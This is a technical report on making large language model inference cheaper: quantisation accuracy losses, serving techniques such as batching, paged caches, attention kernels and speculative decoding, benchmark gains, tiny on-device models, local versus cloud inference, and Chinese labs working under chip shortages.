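At 8 bits the loss is usually too small to measure. Kurtić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 in all three of its sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. With 8-bit floating-point weights and activations, each kept at least 99% of its original average on two collections of standard tests. With 4-bit weights they kept between 96% and nearly 100%, and the smallest model lost the most. Kurt's results in the table are similar. The average falls by 0.3 points at Q4_K_M and by 4 points at Q3_K_S, and the maths score by more than 9. (Some of the 5-bit and 6-bit formats beat the original on maths, which is probably noise.)

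Performance on hard reasoning drops first when a model is stored in fewer bits. Lian and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The original model solved 23. With AWQ, another common quantisation method, it solved 24 at 4 bits but only 6 at 3 bits. Its average on three less demanding tests fell by just 3.3 points at 3 bits. The one-problem gain at 4 bits is not meaningful, but the fall from 23 to 6 is hard to put down to chance. The larger Qwen3-30B fell from 26 to 22 with the same method.

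Results at 2 bits vary. Qamar and colleagues found that storing Llama 3.1 8B in a 2-bit format, Q2_K, lowered its score only from 77.3% to 74.6% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical common sense. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed in every model it covers with the same format. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) presents a way to convert already trained reasoning models to 1.58 bits, the information in a choice among three values, using far fewer resources than retraining them would.

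### Losses that averages hide

A model stored in fewer bits can get nearly the same score while giving different answers. When Qamar and colleagues reduced Llama 3.1 8B to Q4_0, its PIQA score fell by 0.1 points, yet about 75 of the 1,838 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The newer Q4_K format changed about 50. Rounding doesn't cause all such changes. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that 8-bit weights flipped 3.4% of a model's graded answers, while restarting the original model and sending it the same requests in a different order flipped about 1.7%. For most users the changes cancel out. They matter more to a developer who has checked that a model handles particular cases correctly, because some of those cases may now fail.

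Some tests can't detect the damage from storing a model in fewer bits. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2B answered yes every time, so both scored 62.2% at every precision that Qamar and colleagues tried, down to 2 bits.

Losses were much larger in tests on long documents. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models on tasks such as finding a fact in a text of up to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over all tasks, two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one percentage point each, and three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The method with the largest loss, BNB-nf4, is a default in widely used software. On a retrieval test in 26 languages, it reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points but did not harm that of Qwen 2.5 72B, which is almost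 the same size. Losses were smaller in English than in other languages. Kurtić and colleagues had found a drop of only about one point on a similar test with a 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B, but they used a different method and averaged over texts as short as 4,000 tokens. Mekala and colleagues suspect that such averaging can hide losses on the longest texts.

Even an 8-bit model can lose accuracy. *OWL* (2025) reports that an 8-bit Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 25 points at recognising translated passages from books, while a 4-bit version had no such drop. This looks more like a fault in one conversion than a limit of 8-bit numbers, but an operator who ran only the usual tests would have missed it.

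Quantisation can also make a model generate more tokens. Lian and colleagues found that a 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to complete a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 285 for the original, although its kernels could generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. It needed more tokens to reach its answers, and often repeated or rechecked steps. Across six reasoning tests, GPTQ lengthened the model's reasoning by 12% at 4 bits and 49% at 3 bits. If each token comes 1.3 times as fast and the answer is 12% longer, the model finishes only about 1.16 times as fast. With AWQ at 3 bits, the output was nearly four times as long as the original's, which would cancel any plausible gain in speed. The 30-billion-weight model generated only 4% more tokens with GPTQ at 4 bits, so it kept most of the benefit.

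### Where the savings run out

Better training may make models harder to compress. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that rounding harms models much more when they have been trained on a lot of text for their size. It argues that this happens because weights move only within a narrow range late in training, and coarse rounding pushes them out of it. That would be a problem for phones, because developers train small models heavily to get better results from few weights.

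*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes the cause. In its experiments, small models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens had similar quantisation errors. The errors jumped when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell towards the end of training. If this is right, developers could make models easier to compress by changing the learning rate, without training them less. Neither result rules out storing current models in 4 bits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and it still lost very little at 4 bits in Kurt's tests.

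The chip also limits the savings, but they can be large when a model serves one user at a time. Kurtić and colleagues needed 16 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips to run Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, but only four with 4-bit weights, which also cut the time for a typical code completion from 82 seconds to 49.

The gain shrinks when the chip handles many requests at once. On an A6000, an Nvidia workstation card, 4-bit weights made Llama 3.1 8B about 2.4 times cheaper per request when it handled one request at a time. When it handled many together, they raised output by only 8%, while 8-bit weights and activations raised it by 38%. In the earlier H100 example, arithmetic became the bottleneck at 214 users, but with 4.5-bit weights that happens at about 60. Beyond 214 users, the shorter weights help only by leaving more memory free for requests. That extra memory can be important for large models.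 On 16 H100s, 4-bit weights still tripled the output of Llama 3.1 405B.

Shorter numbers speed up the arithmetic only if the software shortens both weights and activations and the chip has circuits for numbers of that length. The A100 has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Mekala and colleagues had to move their tests of that format to H100s. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones but has no fast 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia added in its next generation, Blackwell. GGUF files can store weights in MXFP4, one of the 4-bit formats that Blackwell chips can multiply directly. On an H100, the same file saves memory, but the software has to convert the weights to a longer format before the chip can multiply them.

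## How does serving software get more answers from the same data-centre chips?

Serving software, such as the inference framework vLLM, handles requests from many users. It uses time that a data-centre chip would otherwise spend waiting for memory, mostly by processing many requests together. It can get a hundred times as many tokens from a chip as code that handles one request at a time. Improving serving software that already works well brings gains ranging from nothing to a little under threefold.

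### Why one user leaves the chip idle

The standard H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second and performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its memory is a little slower and its arithmetic faster than in the version used in the earlier example. For one user with a short text, the limits for the 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits are:

memory: 3,350 GB a second ÷ 16 GB per token = 209 tokens a second

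arithmetic: 989 trillion ÷ 16 billion operations per token = about 62,000 tokens a second

The lower limit applies, so the chip uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models how fast different chip designs could generate text, also estimates 1% or less for small batches.

Batching narrows the gap by reading the weights once for many users. At 16 bits, the chip performs one operation per byte read for each token in the batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives this rule for a single layer. The H100 can perform 989 ÷ 3.35 = 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so roughly 300 users would keep its arithmetic units busy. Below that number, extra users add almost no time to a step, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds for one user or for 200.

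The H100's predecessor, the A100, reaches this point at about 160 users, going by the speeds listed in *PAPI* (2025). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic more than on its memory. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the H100 in more situations, so good batching software helps it more.

### How stored context lowers the limit

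The KV cache holds two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and values, so that the chip doesn't have to calculate them again at every step. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives its size at 16 bits:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, which comes to about 131 KB per token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes up 131 MB, and an average request of 6,800 tokens takes up 0.89 GB.

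Each user has a separate cache, and the chip has to read every cache at each step. *PAPI* found that larger batches increased the operations per byte in the weight layers but not in attention, the part of the model that reads the cache. The table shows how this affects the theoretical limits of an H100 with 80 GB of memory.

| Users | Tokens stored per user | Data read per step | Tokens a second per user | Total tokens a second | Arithmetic used |
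|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 16 GB | 209 | 209 | 0.3% |
| 32 | almost none | 16 GB | 209 | 6,700 | 11% |
| 300 | almost none | 16 GB | 206 | 61,800 | 100% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 55 GB | 61 | 18,200 | 29% |
| 71 | 6,800 | 79 GB | 42 | 3,000 | 5% |

With 1,000 tokens per user, the caches take longer to read than the weights. Once a user's text passes about 400 tokens, reading that user's cache takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic, so no batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. With 6,800 tokens per user, the chip also runs out of memory at 71 users. *LIMINAL* similarly found that arithmetic was the limit in only a few cases, even at the largest batches it considered, and that arithmetic mattered less as texts got longer.

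### Continuous batching

Requests arrive at different times, and nobody knows in advance how long the answers will be. A simple server collects requests into a batch and runs it until the longest answer is finished. If four answers are 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens long, the batch runs for 1,000 steps and could produce 4,000 tokens, but produces only 1,600.

With continuous batching, the server replaces finished requests with new ones after every step, so a new request can start after waiting for a single step (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*). In the example, this would raise output by up to 2.5 times if enough requests were waiting.

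This kind of batching contributed to the speech model's hundredfold gain in the first section. Gains are smaller when a server already batches. Red Hat tuned its serving software for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and got 40% more output from a better batch size. Letting the CPU schedule work without making the GPU wait added 12.8%, and recording a sequence of kernel launches and replaying it all at once added 6%. If each gain built on the previous one, the total is 67%.

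### Paged cache memory

A server can batch only as many requests as it has memory for. Early serving systems stored each request's cache in one continuous block and reserved enough memory for the longest text the model allowed. Kwon and colleagues give the example of OPT-13B, an older Meta model that needs 800 KB of cache per token, or 1.6 GB for its maximum of 2,048 tokens. On an A100 with 40 GB, the weights leave about 12 GB for caches, so the server can reserve space for seven requests. If requests averaged 500 tokens and the server reserved only the memory they used, 30 would fit. In the systems that Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20–38% of the cache memory held data for actual tokens.

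PagedAttention reduces wasted memory by copying a method that operating systems use for ordinary memory. It divides the cache into small blocks, which can be anywhere in memory. The server gives a request a new block only when the last one is full, and keeps a list of which blocks belong to which request. If each block holds 16 tokens, at most 15 places per request go unused. Several answers to the same prompt can also share the prompt's blocks.

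Kwon and colleagues built vLLM around this method. It served 2 to 4 times as many requests as FasterTransformer and Orca, the best systems of the time, with the same delay for users. Orca already used continuous batching, so vLLM's gain over Orca was in addition to the gain from batching. The improvement was larger for long texts and large models, where the cache takes up more memory.

Paging also slows down the attention kernels, which have to look up where each block is. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *vAttention*, found that paged kernels processed prompts up to 37% more slowly than unpaged ones in one library and up to 42% more slowly in another, and generated text up to 12% more slowly. For most servers, the gain from the larger batch far outweighs this slowdown, but a service with long prompts and short answers could lose much of the benefit.

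### Attention kernels that avoid memory traffic

In attention, the model scores each token against the earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to average the earlier tokens' values. A simple kernel writes the full table of scores to memory. An 8,000-token prompt gives a table of 64 million entries. Llama 3.1 8B needs 32 such tables in each of its 32 layers, totalling 131 GB at 16 bits per entry. An H100 would take 78 milliseconds to write the tables and read them back once, while the prompt's main arithmetic would take about 130 milliseconds at peak speed.

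FlashAttention avoids this by working through the table in small tiles that fit in the chip's fast on-chip memory. The difficulty is that each proportion depends on all the scores in its row, including those the kernel hasn't reached yet. *AVO* (2026) describes the solution, which is to keep running totals for each row: the highest score so far (m), a sum (s) and a weighted sum of values (o). If the highest score rises to m′ in the next tile, the kernel rescales the old totals and adds the new terms:

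s becomes s × e^(m − m′) + sum of e^(score − m′)

o becomes o × e^(m − m′) + sum of e^(score − m′) × value

At the end of the row, the result is o ÷ s, which matches the simple kernel's result apart from rounding. The full table never goes to main memory, so the chip moves far less data, though it does slightly more arithmetic.

Well-written kernels still differ a lot in speed. Prabhu and colleagues found vLLM's own paged kernel up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2. The best design also depends on the chip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but the units that calculate exponentials didn't speed up as much and became the bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 therefore approximates exponentials with polynomials, which other units on the chip can calculate.

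The remaining gains on Blackwell are modest. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on the same B200 chip, but that average includes kernels used only in training. The new kernel was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4 when each token is processed using only earlier ones, which is the case that matters most for reading prompts.

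AI agents now write attention kernels too. *AVO* uses them to improve kernels over many rounds, and *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports agent-written kernels that were twice as fast as FlashAttention-4 on a set of unusual cases on Blackwell. But those cases took FlashAttention-4 only 50 to 100 microseconds, and most of the difference was the time FlashAttention-4's Python code took to start the kernel. Once started, the kernels ran at about the same speed. The agents' advantage over open-source kernels also shrinks when the comparison includes cuDNN, Nvidia's library, which was the fastest existing option in 92 of 124 Blackwell scenarios.

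Cutting the overhead around a kernel still saves meaningful time on short jobs. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, a copy from the GPU to the CPU took about 38 microseconds per call, which had hidden that the agents' kernel was already faster than the original. One such copy would make almost no difference to a prompt that takes a tenth of a second to process.

### Prompt caching

Many requests begin with text the server has already processed, such as a company's standard instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. If the server still has the KV cache for that text, it only needs to process the new part. This technique, called prompt caching, substantially reduces the number of operations the chip performs, unlike batching or better attention kernels.

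Caching suits AI agents especially well, because they send the whole history of their work with each request. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a benchmark based on recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median request is 140,000 tokens long, and in theory a server could take a median of 99.2% of the input from its cache. At that rate, the server would have to process only about 1,100 new tokens for a request of median length.

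Real servers will do worse, because they have to keep the cache until the next request arrives. With Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for 140,000 tokens would take up 18 GB, more than the model, and an 80 GB chip would have room for only three such caches alongside the model. Serving software therefore moves older caches to the computer's ordinary memory or to disk, which are cheaper but slower, so the saving in chips comes with extra spending on storage.

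### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses a chip's idle arithmetic capacity to generate several tokens each time the chip reads the model's weights. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. If the predictions are good, the large model produces several tokens in about the time it normally takes to produce one.

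An acceptance rule ensures that the draft model doesn't change the output. Suppose the large model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it probability q:

chance of accepting the token = the smaller of 1 and p ÷ q

If the large model rejects a token, it discards that token and all the guesses that follow. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which it assigns a higher probability (p) than the smaller model does (q), with each token's chance proportional to p − q.

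For example, suppose the next word can only be "cat" or "dog". The large model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft model 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes "cat" 80% of the time, and the large model accepts it with a probability of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75%, so "cat" comes out 60% of the time. The draft model proposes "dog" the other 20% of the time, and the large model always accepts it. "Dog" also replaces "cat" in the 20% of cases where "cat" is rejected, so "dog" comes out 40% of the time, and both results match the large model's own probabilities exactly.

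Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions of the method in vLLM on H100s. In practice the outputs weren't always identical to the originals, because GPUs round sums slightly differently depending on how they divide the work. The speedup depends on how often the large model accepts a guess and on how much the guesses cost. With three guesses and an acceptance chance of a for each, the average number of tokens per pass is roughly:

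1 + a + a² + a³

Liu and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 75% for a 70-billion-weight Llama model on maths problems, with each guess taking about 12.5% as long as a pass of the large model. That gives 2.7 tokens in the time of 1.375 passes, which is about twice as fast. For an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the acceptance rate was 81%, but each guess took about 37.5% as long as a pass, which limits the speedup to about 1.4 times. Some versions avoid a separate draft model by adding small prediction layers to the large one or copying phrases from earlier in the text. Copying works well for editing code, where much of the output repeats the input.

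Larger batches reduce the gain, because they leave less of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. With three guesses, each pass processes four tokens per user, so an H100 with short texts reaches its arithmetic limit at about 74 users instead of 295. Liu and colleagues found that one version, EAGLE, made Llama 3.1 8B 1.73 times as fast for a single request but only 1.21 times as fast for a batch of 128. In *AgentSpec* (2026), a newer version sped up a coding agent by more than 2.5 times for a single request but slowed it down at batch sizes above 32.

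The quality of the code probably explains some of this disagreement. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier test in which EAGLE's speedup in vLLM fell from 1.3 times at a batch size of 2 to 0.7 times, a slowdown, at 48. After extensive tuning, the paper reports speedups of 1.4 to 2 times at large batch sizes. Text length may matter too. The chip reads each user's cache once for all four tokens, so speculation can still save time when texts are long enough to make reading the cache the bottleneck.

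### Gains on the same chips

The clearest evidence of software's effect comes from running the same model on the same chips with newer code. MLPerf Inference is an industry benchmark that companies enter about twice a year. Nvidia compared entries from two rounds six months apart, versions 5.1 and 6.0, for the GB300, a Blackwell system with 72 chips.

| Model and test | Version 5.1 (tokens a second per chip) | Version 6.0 | Gain |
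|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

In the offline test, all the requests are available from the start, while in the server test they arrive over time and responses must meet time limits. With DeepSeek R1, the server result rose from half the offline result to 82% of it, so much of the improvement came from losing less output to the time limits. Nvidia attributes the improvement to faster kernels, fewer separate kernels and a more even division of prompts among the chips.

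HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that by the next round, in September 2026, Nvidia's software had improved performance by up to another 1.6 times since version 6.0. New chips bring gains of a similar size. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page puts the throughput of its newer Vera Rubin system at up to 3.7 times that of the GB300. The Decoder notes that people shouldn't confuse gains from software with gains from new chips when they compare companies' headline figures.

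MLPerf entries come from companies that want to win, and a new chip's first entry uses software that engineers have had little time to improve. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) shows more clearly what happens as the software matures. This open benchmark regularly reruns the latest serving software on many kinds of chips. Between October 2025 and February 2026, output per chip doubled at some speeds on Nvidia's B200, and AMD's MI355X almost doubled its output in under two months. The older H200 didn't improve over four months with one of Nvidia's frameworks, because it was already close to its theoretical peak for that job.

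### Why the gains don't multiply

Several of these techniques use the same idle time. If batching already keeps the arithmetic units busy, speculative decoding has little left to use. *Parallel-Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that its method had a smaller advantage over a competing one in vLLM than in a slower framework. vLLM was faster overall, at 858 tokens a second compared with 718, but it reached the arithmetic limit sooner, which left less spare time for guessing tokens. Storing the weights in fewer bits also reduces idle time, because the chip spends less time waiting for them to load.

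Other techniques should combine well but don't yet. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's software handled several optimisations well one at a time, including using 4-bit numbers, processing prompts and generating answers on separate groups of chips, and spreading a model's parts across many chips. Together they were much less effective than expected, and at some speeds several machines performed worse per chip than a single machine. The fault is in the software, so AMD can fix it.

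Operators also have to choose between total output and speed for each user. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut output per chip from about 5,900 to 200. A claim that new software doubles throughput therefore means little unless it includes the speed per user. Customers pay for speed. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode, at 6 to 12 times the price, and they argue that it needed no new hardware.

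TileRT, a serving engine built for speed, is an extreme case. It combines thousands of kernels into one that keeps running, which avoids the delays of starting and stopping them. SemiAnalysis measured 494 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, on eight B200 chips. The best ordinary engine reached 136 at the same precision. Memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500 without speculative decoding, so TileRT still has room to improve. But it handles only one request at a time, and on longer prompts it produced about a third fewer tokens per chip than an ordinary engine serving 12 users on newer chips.

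Finally, utilisation can't exceed 100%. Code that uses 10% of a chip's arithmetic capacity could in principle become ten times faster, but code that already uses 50% can at most double its speed. In the measurements from the first section, prompt processing already used 73–97% of that capacity in the main matrix steps, so better kernels could make those steps at most 1.4 times as fast. Text generation often reaches the chip's memory bandwidth limit long before its arithmetic limit, and software can't raise either limit.

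One H100 can run the 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits at a rate of at most about 62,000 tokens a second. A server that already produces 40,000 tokens a second can therefore gain at most another 55% from better code. To go further, the operator would need numbers with fewer bits, a model that requires fewer operations, or more chips.

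## For which jobs has better software replaced hardware?

Better software replaces hardware most clearly when the job is small and doesn't grow. A smart speaker has to recognise one phrase, and once a chip that costs a few dollars can do that, a faster one adds nothing. Smaller models and better software also let personal computers answer many questions that people now send to data centres, and help Chinese companies get more out of the chips they can buy. The savings in both cases are large too, but it's less clear that anyone has bought less hardware as a result.

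### Wake words and sensors on microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, like the one that runs a thermostat or a washing machine. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's version of TensorFlow Lite for these chips. According to the paper, the chips typically cost less than a few dollars and draw as little as a few milliwatts, while phone and desktop processors need watts. Many lack an operating system, a file system and circuits for floating-point arithmetic, so developers compile the model into the program itself. The program also gives the framework one fixed block of memory to work in.

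One of the chips tested runs at 96 MHz and has 1 MB of flash storage and 0.38 MB of working memory. Google's model for detecting the phrase "OK Google" needs at most 13 KB of working memory, about 1/600,000 of what an 8 GB phone has. Storage is often the tighter limit. Models for these chips usually take up a few hundred kilobytes. A 300 KB model with 8-bit weights would need 1.2 MB with 32-bit weights, which is more than this chip's entire flash storage.

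Shorter numbers also save time. *Edge Impulse* (2022), which describes a platform for building such models, gives timings for a wake-word model and a person detector on three small boards. The table shows seconds per input, including preparation time.

| Board | Wake word, full precision | Wake word, 8-bit | Person detector, full precision | Person detector, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino Nano 33 | 3.01 | 0.46 | not listed | 0.82 |
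| ESP-EYE | 0.95 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 0.70 |
| Raspberry Pi Pico | 6.29 | 1.71 | not listed | 2.29 |

The audio clips in the standard wake-word test last about one second. At full precision the Arduino takes three seconds to process each clip, so it can't keep up with live sound. With 8-bit numbers it finishes in under half a second, so the manufacturer doesn't need a faster board. The Pico is too slow at either precision. The person detector has no full-precision result on two of the boards, probably because the full-precision version didn't fit.

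Better kernels can also substitute for a faster chip. On a 10 MHz signal processor, David and colleagues ran the "OK Google" model in 990,400 cycles with simple kernels and 88,400 with optimised ones. The processor would have to run at about 112 MHz to reach the same speed with the simple kernels. But on a 96 MHz chip, optimised kernels made the same model only about 1.2 times faster.

The other way to avoid a bigger chip is to send the sound to a data centre. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, each speaker would send about 2.8 GB a day, most of it silence or background noise. *Open-source FPGA-ML codesign for the MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2022) notes that running full speech recognition just to catch one word is often impractical because of the power it takes and the loss of privacy. Amazon, Apple, Google and others run small wake-word models on billions of devices, according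 to David and colleagues. Compared with streaming all that sound, these models save an enormous number of data-centre chips, but I doubt any company would have built the streaming system when it could more easily have put a button on the speaker.

Small models also create new uses for chips. In *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, Banbury, Reddi and colleagues (2021) introduced standard tests for very low-power hardware, covering wake words, person detection, image classification and anomaly detection. They expect machine learning on this hardware to make a whole new class of applications possible. A cheap chip saves hardware when it replaces a more expensive one in a speaker, but adds hardware when it goes into a door lock that never had a chip.

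### Chatbot questions on personal computers

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested how much chatbot work personal computers could take over from data centres. They ran more than 20 local models, each of which uses at most 20 billion weights per token, on about a million standalone questions. Half were real ChatGPT prompts, 38,500 were exam questions, and the rest were reasoning problems. The reasoning and exam questions had reference answers. For the ChatGPT prompts, a language model judged whether the local reply was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

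The study's headline figure is that at least one local model gave a good answer to 88.7% of the questions. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, did so for 71.3%. To reach 88.7%, a system would have to pick the right model for each question in advance, from more than 20. A large group of models is also more likely to include a right answer by luck. On an exam question with ten options, 20 independent random guesses include the right answer 88% of the time.

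The word "local" also covers very different machines. GPT-OSS-120B ran on an Apple desktop with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, averaged 49.6%.

Local models handled everyday chat much better than technical reasoning. The best local model did well enough on 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but solved 64.9% of the reasoning problems. In architecture and engineering, the local models together could handle 99% of the chat prompts and 41% of the reasoning problems.

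### How much of the gain came from software

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define intelligence per watt as a model's average accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws. They compared the best local combination of model and chip from 2023 with the best from 2025. The power figures in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
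|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3 times. The study attributes a factor of 3.1 to better models, which matches the rise in accuracy, and 1.7 to better hardware, which matches the fall in power. But accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes. Accuracy per joule, which does, rose about 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware. Newer chips therefore did more than better models to reduce the energy used per correct answer.

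Switching between the inference frameworks vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp on the Apple computer changed accuracy per watt by only 3–12%. Quantisation helped far more. On an iPhone 16 Pro, reducing Qwen3-4B from 16 bits to 4 cut its time per question from 92.5 seconds to 36.8 and its energy from about 1,110 joules to 350, but its accuracy fell from 42.5% to 38.0%.

### What moving the questions would save

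To estimate the savings, Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million questions. A router sent each question either to one of four smaller models on an Apple M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B on Nvidia H200 chips in a data centre. A perfect router would send 80.7% of the questions to the Apple computers, so the data centre would need far fewer chips. Total energy use would be 80.4% lower than if every question went to the large model. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time would save 64.3% of the energy and 59.0% of the cost.

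Most of that saving comes from using smaller models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out, and a data centre could run those models more efficiently. With Qwen3-8B, Nvidia's B200 gave 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max when both handled one question at a time, and about 28 times as many when the B200 handled 64 at once. Personal computers can take over some of data centres' work, but they use more energy than a data centre would with the same small model.

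Moving the questions to people's own computers saves hardware only because people already own them. If each person asks 20 questions a day, the questions the perfect router moves would be spread across 3.2 million computers. Qwen3-4B takes about 3.5 seconds per question on the M4 Max, so each computer would work for about 70 seconds a day, too little to justify buying one just for this job.

### Does local use replace cloud use?

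Replacing a cloud model is harder when the job takes many steps. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can run locally, in two AI assistants built around Claude. Accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. After they adapted the instructions, tools and settings to the small model, its accuracy was still 6 to 17 points below Claude's. A much larger local model, with 122 billion weights, averaged 80.3% across eight tests, compared with 83.5% for Claude. The paper also reports costs about 800 times lower, but that figure includes only the fees users pay for cloud models, not the computer or the electricity.

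Long tasks also use more energy on a personal computer than on a server. In *Intelligence per Watt*, the M4 Max took 11 times as long as a server with eight H100s to run the same model on a set of programming and system tasks, and used 2.9 times as much energy per task.

Apple Intelligence runs models on the device when it can and sends heavier requests to Apple's private cloud, according to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026). Apple's servers don't have to process the requests that the phone handles, but many of those requests might never have gone to a data centre anyway. *OpenJarvis* notes that on-device models mostly do simple things such as completing text or adjusting its tone, and few people would pay a cloud service to complete their text.

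Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026), who worked on both studies, don't expect data centres to shrink. In *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, they call local and cloud computing "complements, not substitutes". They argue that total use is growing faster than cloud capacity, so local models free data-centre chips for harder questions. In their Minions system, however, local computing replaces some cloud computing on a fixed job. A cloud model divides a question about a long document into small tasks, a local model does the reading, and the cloud model combines the results. Minions kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 5.7 times lower cost.

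The argument about total use is plausible, but neither researcher offers data on what users do. A proper test would track the same people's cloud requests before and after they got a good local model. As long as data centres have more requests than they can handle, the freed chips will probably serve other users.

### Chinese developers short of chips

US export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, which gives them a strong reason to save compute through software and model design. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, mainly reduces the resources needed to process long texts. For a million-token text, the model's KV cache takes up about 2% as much memory as in a common design, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B uses that common design, and its cache for a text of that length would need 131 GB, which is more than an H100 holds. A cache 2% of that size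 would need 2.6 GB.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which most of the prompt's tokens skip the full calculation in the last 20 layers. The model therefore uses 8 billion weights per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. These gains are mostly in algorithmic efficiency, though they work only with kernels written for them.

Better software can also reduce the number of chips needed for training. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that China Telecom and Huawei raised training speed by 15–30% on 8,192 Huawei chips, partly by adapting the model to the hardware. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, this gain is equivalent to adding about 1,200 to 2,500 chips. DeepSeek has also published software for running its models on Huawei chips,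 but this replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's rather than with software.

The most dramatic claim comes from MiniMax, a Shanghai company that released its M4 model in December 2026. Its founder, Yan Junjie, told an audience that M4 was 55 times as efficient as the company's system two months earlier. Chi and Xu don't say what he measured, so the number is hard to use, but they describe two of the changes. The model's attention step uses only about 0.2% of the data, and the system keeps some data on solid-state drives.

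Yet Yan gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on building it. MiniMax (2026) titled its announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints". ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quotes a note in DeepSeek's launch announcement that a lack of high-end compute was limiting how many requests the larger version of V4 could serve. DeepSeek expected to cut that version's price once Huawei shipped more chips.

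By November the shortage was affecting ordinary users. *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), reports that DeepSeek's app stopped letting people continue long conversations after 72 hours of inactivity. The app also began reading only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of long files, and told users that it lacked computing power. The 10,000-token limit is 1% of the million tokens that V4 can handle.

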